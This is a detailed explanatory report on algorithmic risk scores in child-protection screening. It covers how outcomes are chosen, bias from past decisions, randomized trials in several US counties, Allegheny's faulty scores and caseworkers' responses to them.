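Community members and others the developers consulted preferred that the tool predict an outcome involving courts and lawyers, because the decision to substantiate an allegation (to record it as confirmed) is largely up to the worker and the agency. In Pennsylvania, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in a 2024 research summary that it had stopped predicting new referrals because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. Its tool now predicts court-ordered removal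 within two years.

Removal still depends on how officials treat families. If they remove children more readily from some families than from others where children are in equal danger, the model will learn that difference as a difference in risk. A similar problem arose in medicine, where an algorithm used spending on care as a stand-in for health needs. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) notes that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

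Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues therefore checked their model against harm itself. Near-fatal maltreatment, fatal maltreatment and homicide were two to five times as common among flagged children as among the others. The model would have flagged ten of the 19 children who died by homicide (53 percent) in an earlier investigation, compared with 9.9 percent of children who didn't die. This is good evidence that the flag is related to serious harm. But the model would have missed the other nine, and with so few deaths, the true share of homicide victims it would flag could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percent.

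Comparisons like this need figures for the children who didn't die. Nash found that 167 deaths followed unsubstantiated allegations and 99 followed substantiated ones, and concluded that substantiated allegations were no more strongly linked to bad outcomes than unsubstantiated ones. He acknowledged that the analysis covered only cases that ended badly. If investigators substantiate, say, one allegation in five, his counts would mean that death was more than twice as common after a substantiated allegation as after an unsubstantiated one.

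### Harm that never enters the records

An agency records harm only if someone notices it, so a flag that directs attention also affects the evidence about how well it works. In the break-even example, staff find 84 harmed children among the flagged cases and 63 among the rest. The other 153 never enter the records. An evaluator using those records would calculate a sensitivity of 84 out of 147, or 57 percent, when the true figure is 40 percent. Harm among unflagged cases would appear to occur at a rate of 0.7 percent instead of 2 percent. The less carefully staff look at unflagged cases, the better the flag appears to perform, unless the agency also examines a random sample of them. Deaths and severe injuries are harder to overlook, which is an argument for using outcomes like AURA's, but they are so rare that most flags for them will be false alarms.

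Records can also make a family look safe because earlier help worked. Zhang and Coston call this problem decision dependency, meaning that past decisions affected the outcomes from which a model learns. Suppose that 40 percent of families of a certain kind would harm a child if the agency did nothing. The agency has screened in 80 of every 100 such families and reduced their rate of harm to 10 percent. The records then show harm in 8 of those 80 families and in 8 of the 20 that it screened out, or 16 percent overall. But a screening team needs to know the risk if it closes the referral, which is 40 percent.

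In symbols, $Y$ is the recorded outcome, $X$ is what the records contain about the family, and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without intervention. An ordinary model estimates $E[Y \mid X]$, the average recorded outcome for families with the same facts, but the team needs $E[Y(0) \mid X]$. One solution is to learn only from cases that the agency screened out, marked $T=0$:

$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[Y \mid X, T=0]$$

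This works only if the agency has screened out some families of every kind. It also requires that, among families with the same recorded facts, those the agency screened out would have fared the same without help as those it screened in. This second assumption is doubtful in casework because teams often act on details in the caller's account that are never entered as data, such as the teacher's unease about the boyfriend. The screened-out families may therefore be safer, which would make the estimate for families like Daniel's too low. The agency is also least likely to see the outcomes of the families it screened out.

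Developers can easily overlook decision dependency. Zhang and Coston asked large language models to write code for a child-welfare prediction model. Without guidance, none of the six language models they tested in August 2026 accounted for it, and five newer ones did so in 23 percent of responses. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 percent of responses across all settings did so correctly.

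### High risk and high benefit

Even a perfect prediction of harm wouldn't show an agency which families it can help. If $Y(1)$ is whether harm occurs with a service and $Y(0)$ is whether it occurs without the service, then the service lowers the chance of harm for families with characteristics $X$ by $E[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X]$. Suppose a service reduces the risk from 40 to 38 percent in one group of families and from 15 to 5 percent in another. Giving a hundred places to the first group would prevent harm in two families, and giving them to the second would prevent it in ten, but an agency that ranked families by risk would give all of them to the first.

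*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should judge prediction tools by what happens to people after decisions change. It cites a study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, which suggested that the system had little or no effect on students' success. Predicting how much each person would benefit from help doesn't guarantee success either. In a large randomized pilot, caseworkers mostly ignored a tool that used such predictions to recommend employment programmes for jobseekers.

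Child-protection tools rarely assess whether the agency's help worked. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) cites a review by Gerchick and colleagues which found that tools instead used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment.

The case for giving priority to high-risk families rests partly on the claim that they benefit more from it. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues argue that a missed conversation or an incomplete assessment does little damage in most low-risk investigations but can have serious consequences in complex ones. If so, extra supervision prevents more harm where the risk is high. That is plausible, but the same may not be true of parenting classes or drug treatment. The finding that 56.9 percent of flagged children entered foster care doesn't settle whether high-risk families benefit more, because it doesn't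 show how many of those children extra support would have kept at home. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) claims significant improvements in child safety from the county's three-office pilot, based on an analysis the county conducted with researchers from the network that had led the model's development.

An agency may also decide that it has a duty to attend first to the children in greatest danger, even if it could prevent more harm elsewhere. That would justify using risk to decide whom to visit first. The caseworker who visits would still have to find out what, if anything, would make the child safer.

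## Do risk scores improve child-protection decisions?

A risk score can rank families well without helping children, because staff may ignore it or already know what it shows. To test whether scores help, researchers have run randomized trials in three American counties, showing the score to some decision-makers and withholding it from others. Other studies compare decisions made before and after an agency introduced a tool, or decisions from morning meetings, where staff had the score, with those from afternoon meetings, where they didn't.

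### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports the most detailed of these trials, which ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers reviewed the referrals that had arrived since their last meeting. Someone read the caller's account aloud before a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the risk score. For about half of the families, the screen showed a number from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest number most prominent. For the rest, it showed no score, and the team followed its usual process. Teams could ignore the score, and they discussed each referral until they all agreed.

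The model closely resembles the one in Haim and Vaithianathan's county, which uses a family's history, not the current allegation, to predict removal. The screen also showed that the chance of removal within two years was under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The teams seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score, never the percentages.

A computer assigned each household, identified by the mother, to one of two groups when it was first reported during the trial, and the household stayed in that group if it was reported again. Because 42 percent of the children were reported again during the trial, letting households switch groups would have mixed the two conditions in a comparison of later injuries. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams recorded the score for at least 73 percent of the children who had one, so the results show the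 effect of making a score available, whether or not the team used it.

Grimon and Mills judged the results by statewide hospital records, which neither the agency nor the model's developers had produced. They counted six kinds of visit that research has linked to maltreatment, but left out the first 30 days after a referral because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for problems that already existed. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

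| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six counts fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant on its own. The 21 percent fall in injury admissions, which the abstract highlights, amounts to about three fewer admissions per 100 children. A harm index that averages the six counts fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the authorities removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the others.

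That p-value is close to the threshold for statistical significance, so it matters how Grimon and Mills chose the index. They detailed the hospital outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publish plans for their trials, on 22 September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records. They did not say in advance how they would combine the outcomes into an index. Most of the alternatives they tried gave similar results, but a count of distinct visits fell by 13 percent with a p-value of 0.100.

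Most strikingly, 60 percent fewer children ended up in the worst 1 percent of the harm index when teams had the score. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison, and it rests on only about 47 children, roughly 30 of them in the control group, so a few families could change the result considerably.

Two checks support the main finding. For 11 percent of the children in the score group, the team tried to look up the score but the system failed to show it. These children fared no better than the control group. The share of children who went to hospital for any reason also barely changed, so families were probably not just avoiding doctors.

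The developers' team, which ran the randomization, also mistakenly overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded, and moved 80 children in the analysis from the control group to the score group partway through. Under the assumption least favourable to the tool, that none of these 80 had a relevant hospital visit, the p-value for the harm index rises to 0.101.

Readers may come across different figures from the same trial because other papers published in 2026 still cite earlier versions of the study. An earlier version reported that injury admissions fell by 29 percent and that teams with the score investigated high-scoring families slightly less often than teams without it. Grimon and Mills later traced the second result to 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow group, where workers didn't use the tool. The 2026 version leaves these children out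 and no longer shows a fall in investigations of high-scoring families.

### Better choices without more investigations

Teams with the score investigated no more families overall, and no more high-scoring families, than teams without it. Both groups screened in about 30 percent of the children, and this share hardly varied with the score. It seems odd that the score could help children when teams didn't follow it.

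Grimon and Mills argue that with the score, the teams investigated just as many families but chose them better. Among children the teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. The agency did not investigate these families, and random assignment had made the referrals with and without the score alike, so the difference should reflect which referrals the teams closed. Among children they screened in, investigators recorded an existing injury for about 11 percent when the team had the score and 6 percent when it did not. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably didn't affect how hard they looked for injuries.

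The difference was especially large at a score of 20. Among children with this score whom the teams screened out, the harm index was later almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had not been shown the score, compared with 0.1 when they had. The teams investigated about the same share of children with this score in both conditions, but apparently chose different kinds of children.

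A good team may have reasons to depart from the score. State law requires an investigation of some allegations even if the family has no history, and it doesn't allow an investigation based on history alone. Another visit may also add little if the agency already knows the family well. Investigators had visited 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the year before the referral.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving teams the work of piecing together a long history, which left more effort for the new allegation. They illustrate the idea with a simple model. A team wants to know a child's true risk $r$ but has only an impression $m = r + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. Its best estimate is a weighted average of the impression and the average risk $\alpha$ of all children:

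$$E[r \mid m] = (1-\gamma)\alpha + \gamma m, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true risk, $\gamma$ is one half, and the team should give its impression and the average equal weight. If a summary of the history halves the variance of the noise, $\gamma$ rises to two-thirds and the variance of the team's errors falls by a third. The team gets better at telling high-risk families from low-risk ones, even though the score includes no recommendation about which to investigate. The model shows that the explanation is consistent, but it assumes that the score reduces noise, which is in doubt.

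The benefits were concentrated in the more complicated referrals, as this explanation predicts. About half of the children had notes containing a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and almost all of the reduction in harm occurred among them. The same was true of children whose referrals were discussed for at least 15 minutes. However, seeing any number, high or low, might have reminded teams to consider the family's history, and Grimon and Mills say they can't rule this out.

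The trial also provides some evidence that low scores did not often cause omission errors, in which teams close dangerous cases. Frequent errors of this kind should have increased harm among the screened-out children, but harm fell. Low scores could still have put some children at a disadvantage without changing the average much, and the trial was too small to identify them.

### What the discussion notes suggest about attention

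A team member typed notes during each meeting, and Grimon and Mills used these to look for changes in what the teams discussed. They first had software sort the language of the notes into 131 topics and tested whether they could predict from the topics if a team had seen a score. The predictions reached about 55 percent on the usual measure of ranking accuracy, where guessing gets 50 percent, so the discussions differed, but only slightly.

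They then searched the notes for words from two lists. The first list covered family structure, with terms such as "sibling", "older child" and "custody". Notes on 59 percent of the children in the control group contained at least one of these terms, and the score raised this share by 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.059). The second list covered time and change, with terms such as "prior", "new", "current" and "immediate". Notes on 65 percent of the control group contained at least one of these, and the score raised this share by 4.3 points (p = 0.039).

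Grimon and Mills take this as a sign that the score drew attention to facts that complement it. The model summarizes the past, so the team has to work out who has custody now and what has changed since the last referral. In a case like Daniel's, a team that reads a low score as "little history" might be more likely to ask about the new boyfriend and the two-year-old. That would be the opposite of the narrowing found in experiments on radiologists. The result is the only evidence from any of these trials on what teams discussed.

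The word counts could also rise without teams paying broader attention. The time list combines words for new developments with "past", "previous" and "hx" (history), so the count would rise if a team focused more narrowly on history because the score was about history. The screen also listed a score for each child, which might lead a note-taker to write "older child" or "kids" even if no one had thought more about the children.

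The choice of words adds to the doubt. In the AEA RCT Registry, Grimon and Mills said they were particularly interested in the severity of the current allegation, including words that suggest a possible injury. Their article instead reports on words about family structure and time, although the time list includes a few terms for urgency. A p-value of 0.039 is weak evidence when researchers could have tried many word lists. The notes also vary in quality and contain only what someone chose to type.

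None of this shows whether a flagged case takes attention from the next one. Every family in the analysis got a team discussion, with or without a score. Grimon and Mills checked whether children in the control group fared worse on days when more of the other families had scores. They found no sign of this, though their estimates were imprecise. But families in the control group had no score, and a team might treat them quite differently from a low-scoring family discussed right after one that scored 19.

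### Northampton County and the meaning of a placement

The second large trial tested a score with supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomized access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors saw the score alongside the usual case records. With the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care and received services, and little changed for children at lower risk. Later maltreatment referrals also fell.

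These supervisors therefore seem to have acted on high scores, unlike the Colorado teams. The results don't contradict each other, because the two groups made different kinds of decisions. The Colorado teams decided whether the agency should visit a family at all, and the law limited their choice. The Northampton trial concerned investigations, in which a supervisor can ask for closer work on a case and the agency can offer services or seek a placement.

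The additional placements are harder to judge. The models in Colorado, Allegheny County and Los Angeles all predict removal or entry into foster care. If Northampton's model does too, placements among high scorers would also rise if supervisors treated the score as an instruction. Suppose that 48 of every 100 children with the top score would enter foster care if supervisors didn't see the score, and that supervisors who see it place 58. The records would then make the model look more accurate and the placements better targeted, even if the ten additional children were in no more danger than ten lower-scoring children who stayed at home.

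An agency that predicts placement therefore can't also use placement as proof that acting on the prediction was right. The additional placements may have been necessary, but showing this would require evidence that the children were safer than they would have been at home.

The fall in later referrals is better evidence, because teachers, doctors and neighbours make referrals, not the agency. However, a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents the first referral was about, so even unnecessary placements would reduce later referrals about those parents. Services might increase referrals by bringing families into contact with more people who have a duty to report.

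In the Colorado trial, the harm index, which was based on hospital records, fell. The number of repeat referrals fell by only about 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills found that repeat referrals from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from schools rose by 7.6 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Hospital records would therefore measure the Northampton children's safety better than a count of referrals, especially for the children who stayed at home.

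### Smaller effects in two other counties

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the third trial in Douglas County, Colorado, where Wildeman also studied transcripts of team discussions. In their summary of the results, Grimon and Mills say that the score slightly shortened discussions and somewhat changed investigation rates. The trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on children because of its design and disruption from the pandemic. It randomized by team and day, not by family, so a family discussed more than once could have a score one time and not the next. If each meeting had an even chance of having the score, a family discussed three times had a seven in eight chance of being scored at least once.

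In the larger Colorado trial, discussions were about one minute shorter with the score, out of an average of 20 minutes, but this difference could be due to chance. Shorter discussions could mean that teams spent less time searching a file, which is useful, or that they stopped asking questions sooner.

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county that introduced its risk score on 16 December 2021. Because of a technical problem, the system could display the score only in morning meetings, so afternoon teams worked without it. With the score, teams screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the low-risk families they did screen in to the informal track, but their screen-in rate for high-risk referrals didn't change. Haim and Vaithianathan call the effects modest and report that they faded over time, even though teams used the score more. Workers may have learned from the score, or they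 may have kept opening the dashboard while giving it less weight.

The study mainly compares mornings with afternoons after the launch. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, which would have accounted for any lasting differences between the two sessions. According to the article's limitations section, unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible. The mornings and afternoons after the launch differed in other ways. Morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, and parental substance abuse came up more often in the afternoon.

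Some of the article's results also conflict. In one analysis, children whose team used the score were 3.2 percentage points less likely to be referred again within two years, but in another they were five points more likely. Facilitators chose when to consult the score, so neither figure isolates its effect.

The same study contains a more useful test, which separates the effect of a flag from that of the score behind it. The dashboard turned from orange to red when the predicted probability passed 0.73, so families just below and just above that point had almost the same predicted risk but different colours. Teams screened in more of the red families and sent more of them to the formal track, although the county had not told anyone that red meant "investigate". This is some evidence that people treat a colour as a recommendation, but it isn't strong, because Haim and Vaithianathan tested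 four colour boundaries and the results were inconsistent. At one of the others, moving up from "very low" to "low" risk made teams less likely to screen a family in, the opposite of the expected effect.

They suggest that agencies could screen in every high-risk referral by default unless the team gives a reason not to, partly because the score predicts removal better than the teams' decisions do. But the teams, unlike the model, were not trying to predict removal. Grimon and Mills tested a similar rule against hospital records, using the control group to simulate investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Where the rule agreed with the team, they kept the real outcomes. Where only the team had investigated, they assumed that closing the case would have done the child no harm, which favours the rule. Where only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of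 possible benefits. When they assumed realistic benefits, the teams that had the score did slightly better than the rule, though the difference was within the margin of error. Their data therefore give little support to a default based on the score.

The evidence is also mixed for scores that agencies use after they screen in a referral. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a 2024 analysis of 121 counties in which Eiermann found no clear effect on future maltreatment. Racial gaps were smaller, and intervention in poor families may have increased. In a 2022 study, Parker and colleagues compared counties within one state. Investigations of poorer families increased in some counties, and disparities shrank in others.

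### Effects on racial disparities

Critics have long worried that a model trained on past decisions would reproduce the bias in those decisions. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County, where more than half of referrals involve a Black child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions from before and after August 2016, when the county introduced its screening tool. Before then, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in referrals involving Black children than those involving white children. Among families who would have had the same score, the gap was still 6 points.

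After the launch, the 11-point gap narrowed by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or nearly half. To check whether something else was shrinking the removal gap, Rittenhouse and colleagues used referrals that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate regardless of score. They got similar results, but the county had deleted such records from before 2015, which left only a short period for comparison.

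Most of the change occurred among the highest-scoring referrals, for which Allegheny's system recommends an investigation by default. The study therefore tested a score combined with a default, and the score alone might have had a smaller effect. A racial gap can also narrow because an agency investigates more white families, which is a different result from investigating fewer Black families.

Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that Black and white children were both better off because false positives and false negatives fell for both groups. They define these errors by whether a removal followed, so their argument has the same weakness as counting placements in Northampton. If an agency became quicker to remove high-scoring children, fewer of its investigations would count as false positives, even if the children were no safer.

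The Colorado results on race look more dramatic but rest on only 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams were far more likely to screen in Black children than other children when they could not see the score. This gap is 60 percentage points in the article's text but 43 in its regression table. It almost vanished when teams could see the score. But some of the groups behind these figures contain as few as 23 children, and the change was not statistically significant in Grimon and Mills's preregistered analysis.

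Grimon and Mills also estimate that the score narrowed gaps in later harm by 55 to 82 percent for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls. None of these changes is statistically significant on its own. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but they have since traced that result to an error in how they used their statistical software.

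In Northampton, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. So there is no sign in any of the three counties, which have different tools and rules, that showing staff a score widens racial gaps. The evidence on poor families is less reassuring because of the increases Parker and colleagues found in some counties.

### Overlapping counties and ties to the developers

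These studies seem to cover five different counties, although some don't name theirs. The five are Allegheny, Northampton, Douglas, the county in the Colorado trial and the one Haim and Vaithianathan studied. The Colorado trial began 13 months before Haim and Vaithianathan's county had a score, and Black children made up about 4 percent of the children in the trial, compared with 17 percent in Haim and Vaithianathan's data. Douglas County had introduced its tool before either of those counties.

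However, these five tests are not independent, because most of the evidence concerns one group of related tools, which score a family's history from 1 to 20. Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool for the Colorado trial, and Grimon and Mills describe it as similar to the earlier tools in Allegheny and Douglas counties. The Colorado trial county also uses nearly the same model, and the same names for its investigation tracks, as the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied.

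Several of the evaluators also have ties to the people who built these tools. Vaithianathan co-wrote both the morning-and-afternoon study and the Allegheny study. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who worked with her on the Los Angeles model, also co-wrote the Allegheny study. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, but Vaithianathan's centre did the randomization and supplied the scores, and the pair's study is part of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

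These ties don't make the findings wrong. The hospital records came from outside the group, and the 2026 version of the Colorado paper corrects errors that had made its results on disparities look stronger. The ties matter most where evaluators made judgment calls, such as how to combine six hospital outcomes or which words to count in the notes. A team with no stake in the tool could test the claim about attention by searching the same notes for the words about severity and injury that Grimon and Mills originally planned to study.

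## What do caseworkers do when a score is in front of them?

Randomized trials show whether decisions and outcomes change when staff can see a score, but they show much less about how staff discuss it or why they set it aside. Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, fill part of this gap. Wildeman, Martin Eiermann, Maria Fitzpatrick and Katharine Sadowski had the county film screening meetings during its trial. Their transcripts of 41 meetings cover 207 referrals.

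### What teams in Douglas County said about the score

The county told teams with access to the score to discuss the referral and reach an initial view before opening the score. By then they had read the family's history and the new report. On the 20-point scale, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of being removed from home within two years, and children who scored 20 had a 35 percent chance.

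When the score agreed with the team's view, the discussion usually ended. In the transcripts, nobody questioned a score that matched the decision. This saves time, but a team can easily give the agreement too much weight. If a team has decided to close Daniel's referral and then sees a 4, it may take the number as a second opinion on the whole case, even though it reflects only the short history the team has already read.

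Teams had little use for scores in the middle of the range. After a long discussion of a difficult referral, one team found a score of 8, which matched its own uncertainty and didn't help it decide. On another referral, a caseworker called a score of 12 a "very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. As in the larger Colorado trial, teams didn't discuss the percentages on the screen, although they could have chosen a percentage above which they would investigate.

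Caseworkers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, especially surprising ones. They often guessed the score before they opened it, mostly from the length of the family's history. When the actual score was far from their own view, they usually explained why the tool was wrong and kept their decision. Some of these explanations were good. One team thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a parent the child didn't stay with overnight, while the child was living part of the time with a new step-parent. Four times, a team closed a referral because the family already had a social worker or a parent already had a counsellor.

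Other explanations were partly wrong. One caseworker thought a score was low because the history contained only a drink-driving charge, and also thought the tool couldn't detect the parents' recent divorce. The caseworker was right about the divorce, but the model didn't use parents' criminal records, so the charge could not have affected the score. The county had given everyone three hours of training, but some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

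Wildeman and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and in both, caseworkers reconsidered a fact they already had. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing the score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that the child had lacerations and that nobody had ruled out abuse. In the second, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. The score was 20, and a caseworker who felt uneasy about the decision alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a joint investigation.

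The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The estimate is very imprecise: the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about a sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1. The county had also just introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew they were on camera.

The timing of the score probably matters too. If a team forms its view before seeing the score, the score can't have led it to search the file less. The transcripts are therefore good evidence that caseworkers can resist a score that arrives late, but they don't show how the same caseworkers would have read the file if they had seen the score first.

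### The Allegheny tool and its wrong scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. A call screener takes the report, looks up the people involved and recommends a decision, and a supervisor makes the final one. The first version combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county closed the referral, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The screen showed only the highest score that any child on the referral received from either model.

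If any child scored 18 or more on the foster-care model, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still close it after documenting a reason.

For the first two and a half years, some of the scores were wrong. Database queries often returned zero for facts that the county had on record, and the model calculated its score from those zeros. Call screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could see the correct information in the database. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this as a natural experiment, since researchers could not ethically show staff false scores about real children on purpose. They recalculated the correct scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

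Staff treated referrals with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the score blindly. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They also screened in around 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores. When staff investigated referrals in the 11-to-15 group, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

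Staff did pay attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45 percent of these referrals both before and after the launch, but it chose different families. Among referrals whose correct score made screening in mandatory, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent.

The evidence on wrongly high scores is less reassuring. Staff noticed some difference, but they still screened in 57 percent of the cases shown as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all cases shown as mandatory. Some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway, since a correct score of 17 isn't low and even a correct score measures only predicted risk.

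Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared referrals with the same displayed score, accounting for the children's ages, the types of allegation and other details. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral when its score was too low than when it was correct. When the score was too high, they were less likely to screen it in, but by under 4 points.

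The fault may explain some of this imbalance. When a false zero made a score too low, workers could find the missing history in the database, but when a score was too high, they had to notice that nothing in the file justified it. Staff may also have feared closing a dangerous case more than opening a needless one, as Cheng and Chouldechova suggest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought staff were able to correct the scores partly because they could see the original records and partly because many had learned to screen referrals before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova found no sign that this earlier experience was essential, which matters because agencies with high turnover soon run out of people who have it. On referrals without the mandatory label, 11 experienced screeners raised their screen-in rate by about 14 percentage points when the score was too low, and 16 who had started after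 the launch raised theirs by about 15.

The newer screeners followed the displayed score slightly more closely. For each extra point on the scale, they were 1.1 percentage points more likely to screen a referral in, compared with 0.8 for the experienced group. Across the whole scale, that is a difference of about 21 percentage points for newer screeners and 15 for experienced ones. The newer staff worked beside experienced colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen in an office where nobody had ever worked without a score.

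Staff corrected individual cases without noticing the fault. This is understandable, since people who expect a tool to misjudge families can explain any strange number as another misjudgment. Listing the inputs on the screen might have exposed the false zeros, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it could also have done harm if staff had trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

### How workers guessed at the model's logic

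Researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny hotline office in July 2021. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes staff who had used the tool for years but knew very little about it. One screener asked the interviewer how it worked. The county had published technical documents online but deliberately told its own workers little, because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Workers in one of the two states that Bosk and Feely studied had adjusted their entries on a paper form for the same reason.

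Screeners made informal bets on what a score would be, and over time they learned from this which kinds of families tended to score high. They also discussed puzzling scores in their open-plan office, although the official process assigns only one screener and one supervisor to each referral. One supervisor gave the example of a score of 19 that nothing in the allegations seemed to justify.

The workers often used simple facts to correct the tool. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the record included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode it. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a relative visiting the child. The tool had no record of the visit, and the workers screened the referral in. This second case is the closest real parallel to the boyfriend in Daniel's case.

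Staff also asked why a family had a long record. Several referrals in a row can raise the score, but they may come from separated parents who keep reporting each other. A caller might have misread another culture's customs, or a parent's convictions might be ten years old. The county added the type of allegation to the model in 2018 at workers' request. But workers could only choose from fixed categories, so most of what the caller had said still didn't affect the score.

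Workers may describe their own behavior too favorably in interviews. The decisions staff made during the scoring fault are more convincing because they show that staff responded to information missing from the displayed score. The two kinds of evidence are consistent, though the interviews took place more than two years after the county fixed the fault.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combined interviews from the same visits with county data. By its count, supervisors closed the referrals of 21 percent of the children the tool had labelled mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figure of 66 percent screened in implies that staff closed about a third. The exact rate is unclear because the papers used different samples and Cheng's team used corrected scores, but overrides were common by either count.

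They also compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every referral that scored 15 or more. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a co-author's post for the GroupLens research lab at the University of Minnesota, gives figures from a later reanalysis. The rule would have led to investigations of 68 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children, a gap of 18 points. Workers with access to the score investigated 50 percent of Black children and 43 percent of white children, a gap of 7 points. The comparison is less fair because the rule would also have led to investigations of many more families overall. But the original analysis found that workers' decisions produced a smaller gap than the rule at every threshold it tested.

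Most workers said they hadn't set out to narrow the gap. They thought the tool gave too high a score to people who had a lot of contact with public agencies, and Black families in the county tended to have more contact. One worker said a poor family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance. The county had dropped welfare payments from the model by then, but the model still drew on Medicaid records, according to the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), so the worker was at least partly right.

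This seems to conflict with Rittenhouse and colleagues' finding that racial gaps in Allegheny narrowed after the tool arrived, but both can be true. Seeing the score can lead staff to treat Black and white families with the same score more alike, even if Black families score higher on average. The workers' corrections can then offset some of the difference in scores.

The corrections reduced accuracy on one measure, since the tool alone was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict. Cheng and colleagues argue that workers were pursuing other goals, and a screener who closes a referral because there is no present danger isn't trying to predict foster care. But this argument can excuse any error. Settling it would require comparing how safe the children were after the workers and the tool had disagreed.

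### Reports of deference in Spain and a death in Japan

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again by the same person, and the result helps determine whether she gets police protection. Officers fill in one standard form at first and another as the case develops (*Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime*, 2021). Around 60,000 cases are active at any time.

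*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes how unclear questions or bad timing can make the score in these assessments too low, since it depends on a questionnaire that victims answer when they report the violence. Officers can raise the score for this reason, but in most cases they reportedly trusted it despite warning signs. The paper, which is about classifying the risks of AI systems under European law, takes this claim from another source and gives no figures, so it is much weaker evidence than the Allegheny data.

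A high rate of agreement would not prove deference. Suppose a score is right in 90 of 100 cases. An officer who checks each case perfectly will accept it 90 times, and an officer who checks nothing will accept it 100 times. Both accept the score "in most cases" and differ only in the ten cases where it is wrong. The more serious part of the claim is "despite warning signs". To test it, researchers would need to know what officers could see when they decided, because warning signs look clearer after an assault.

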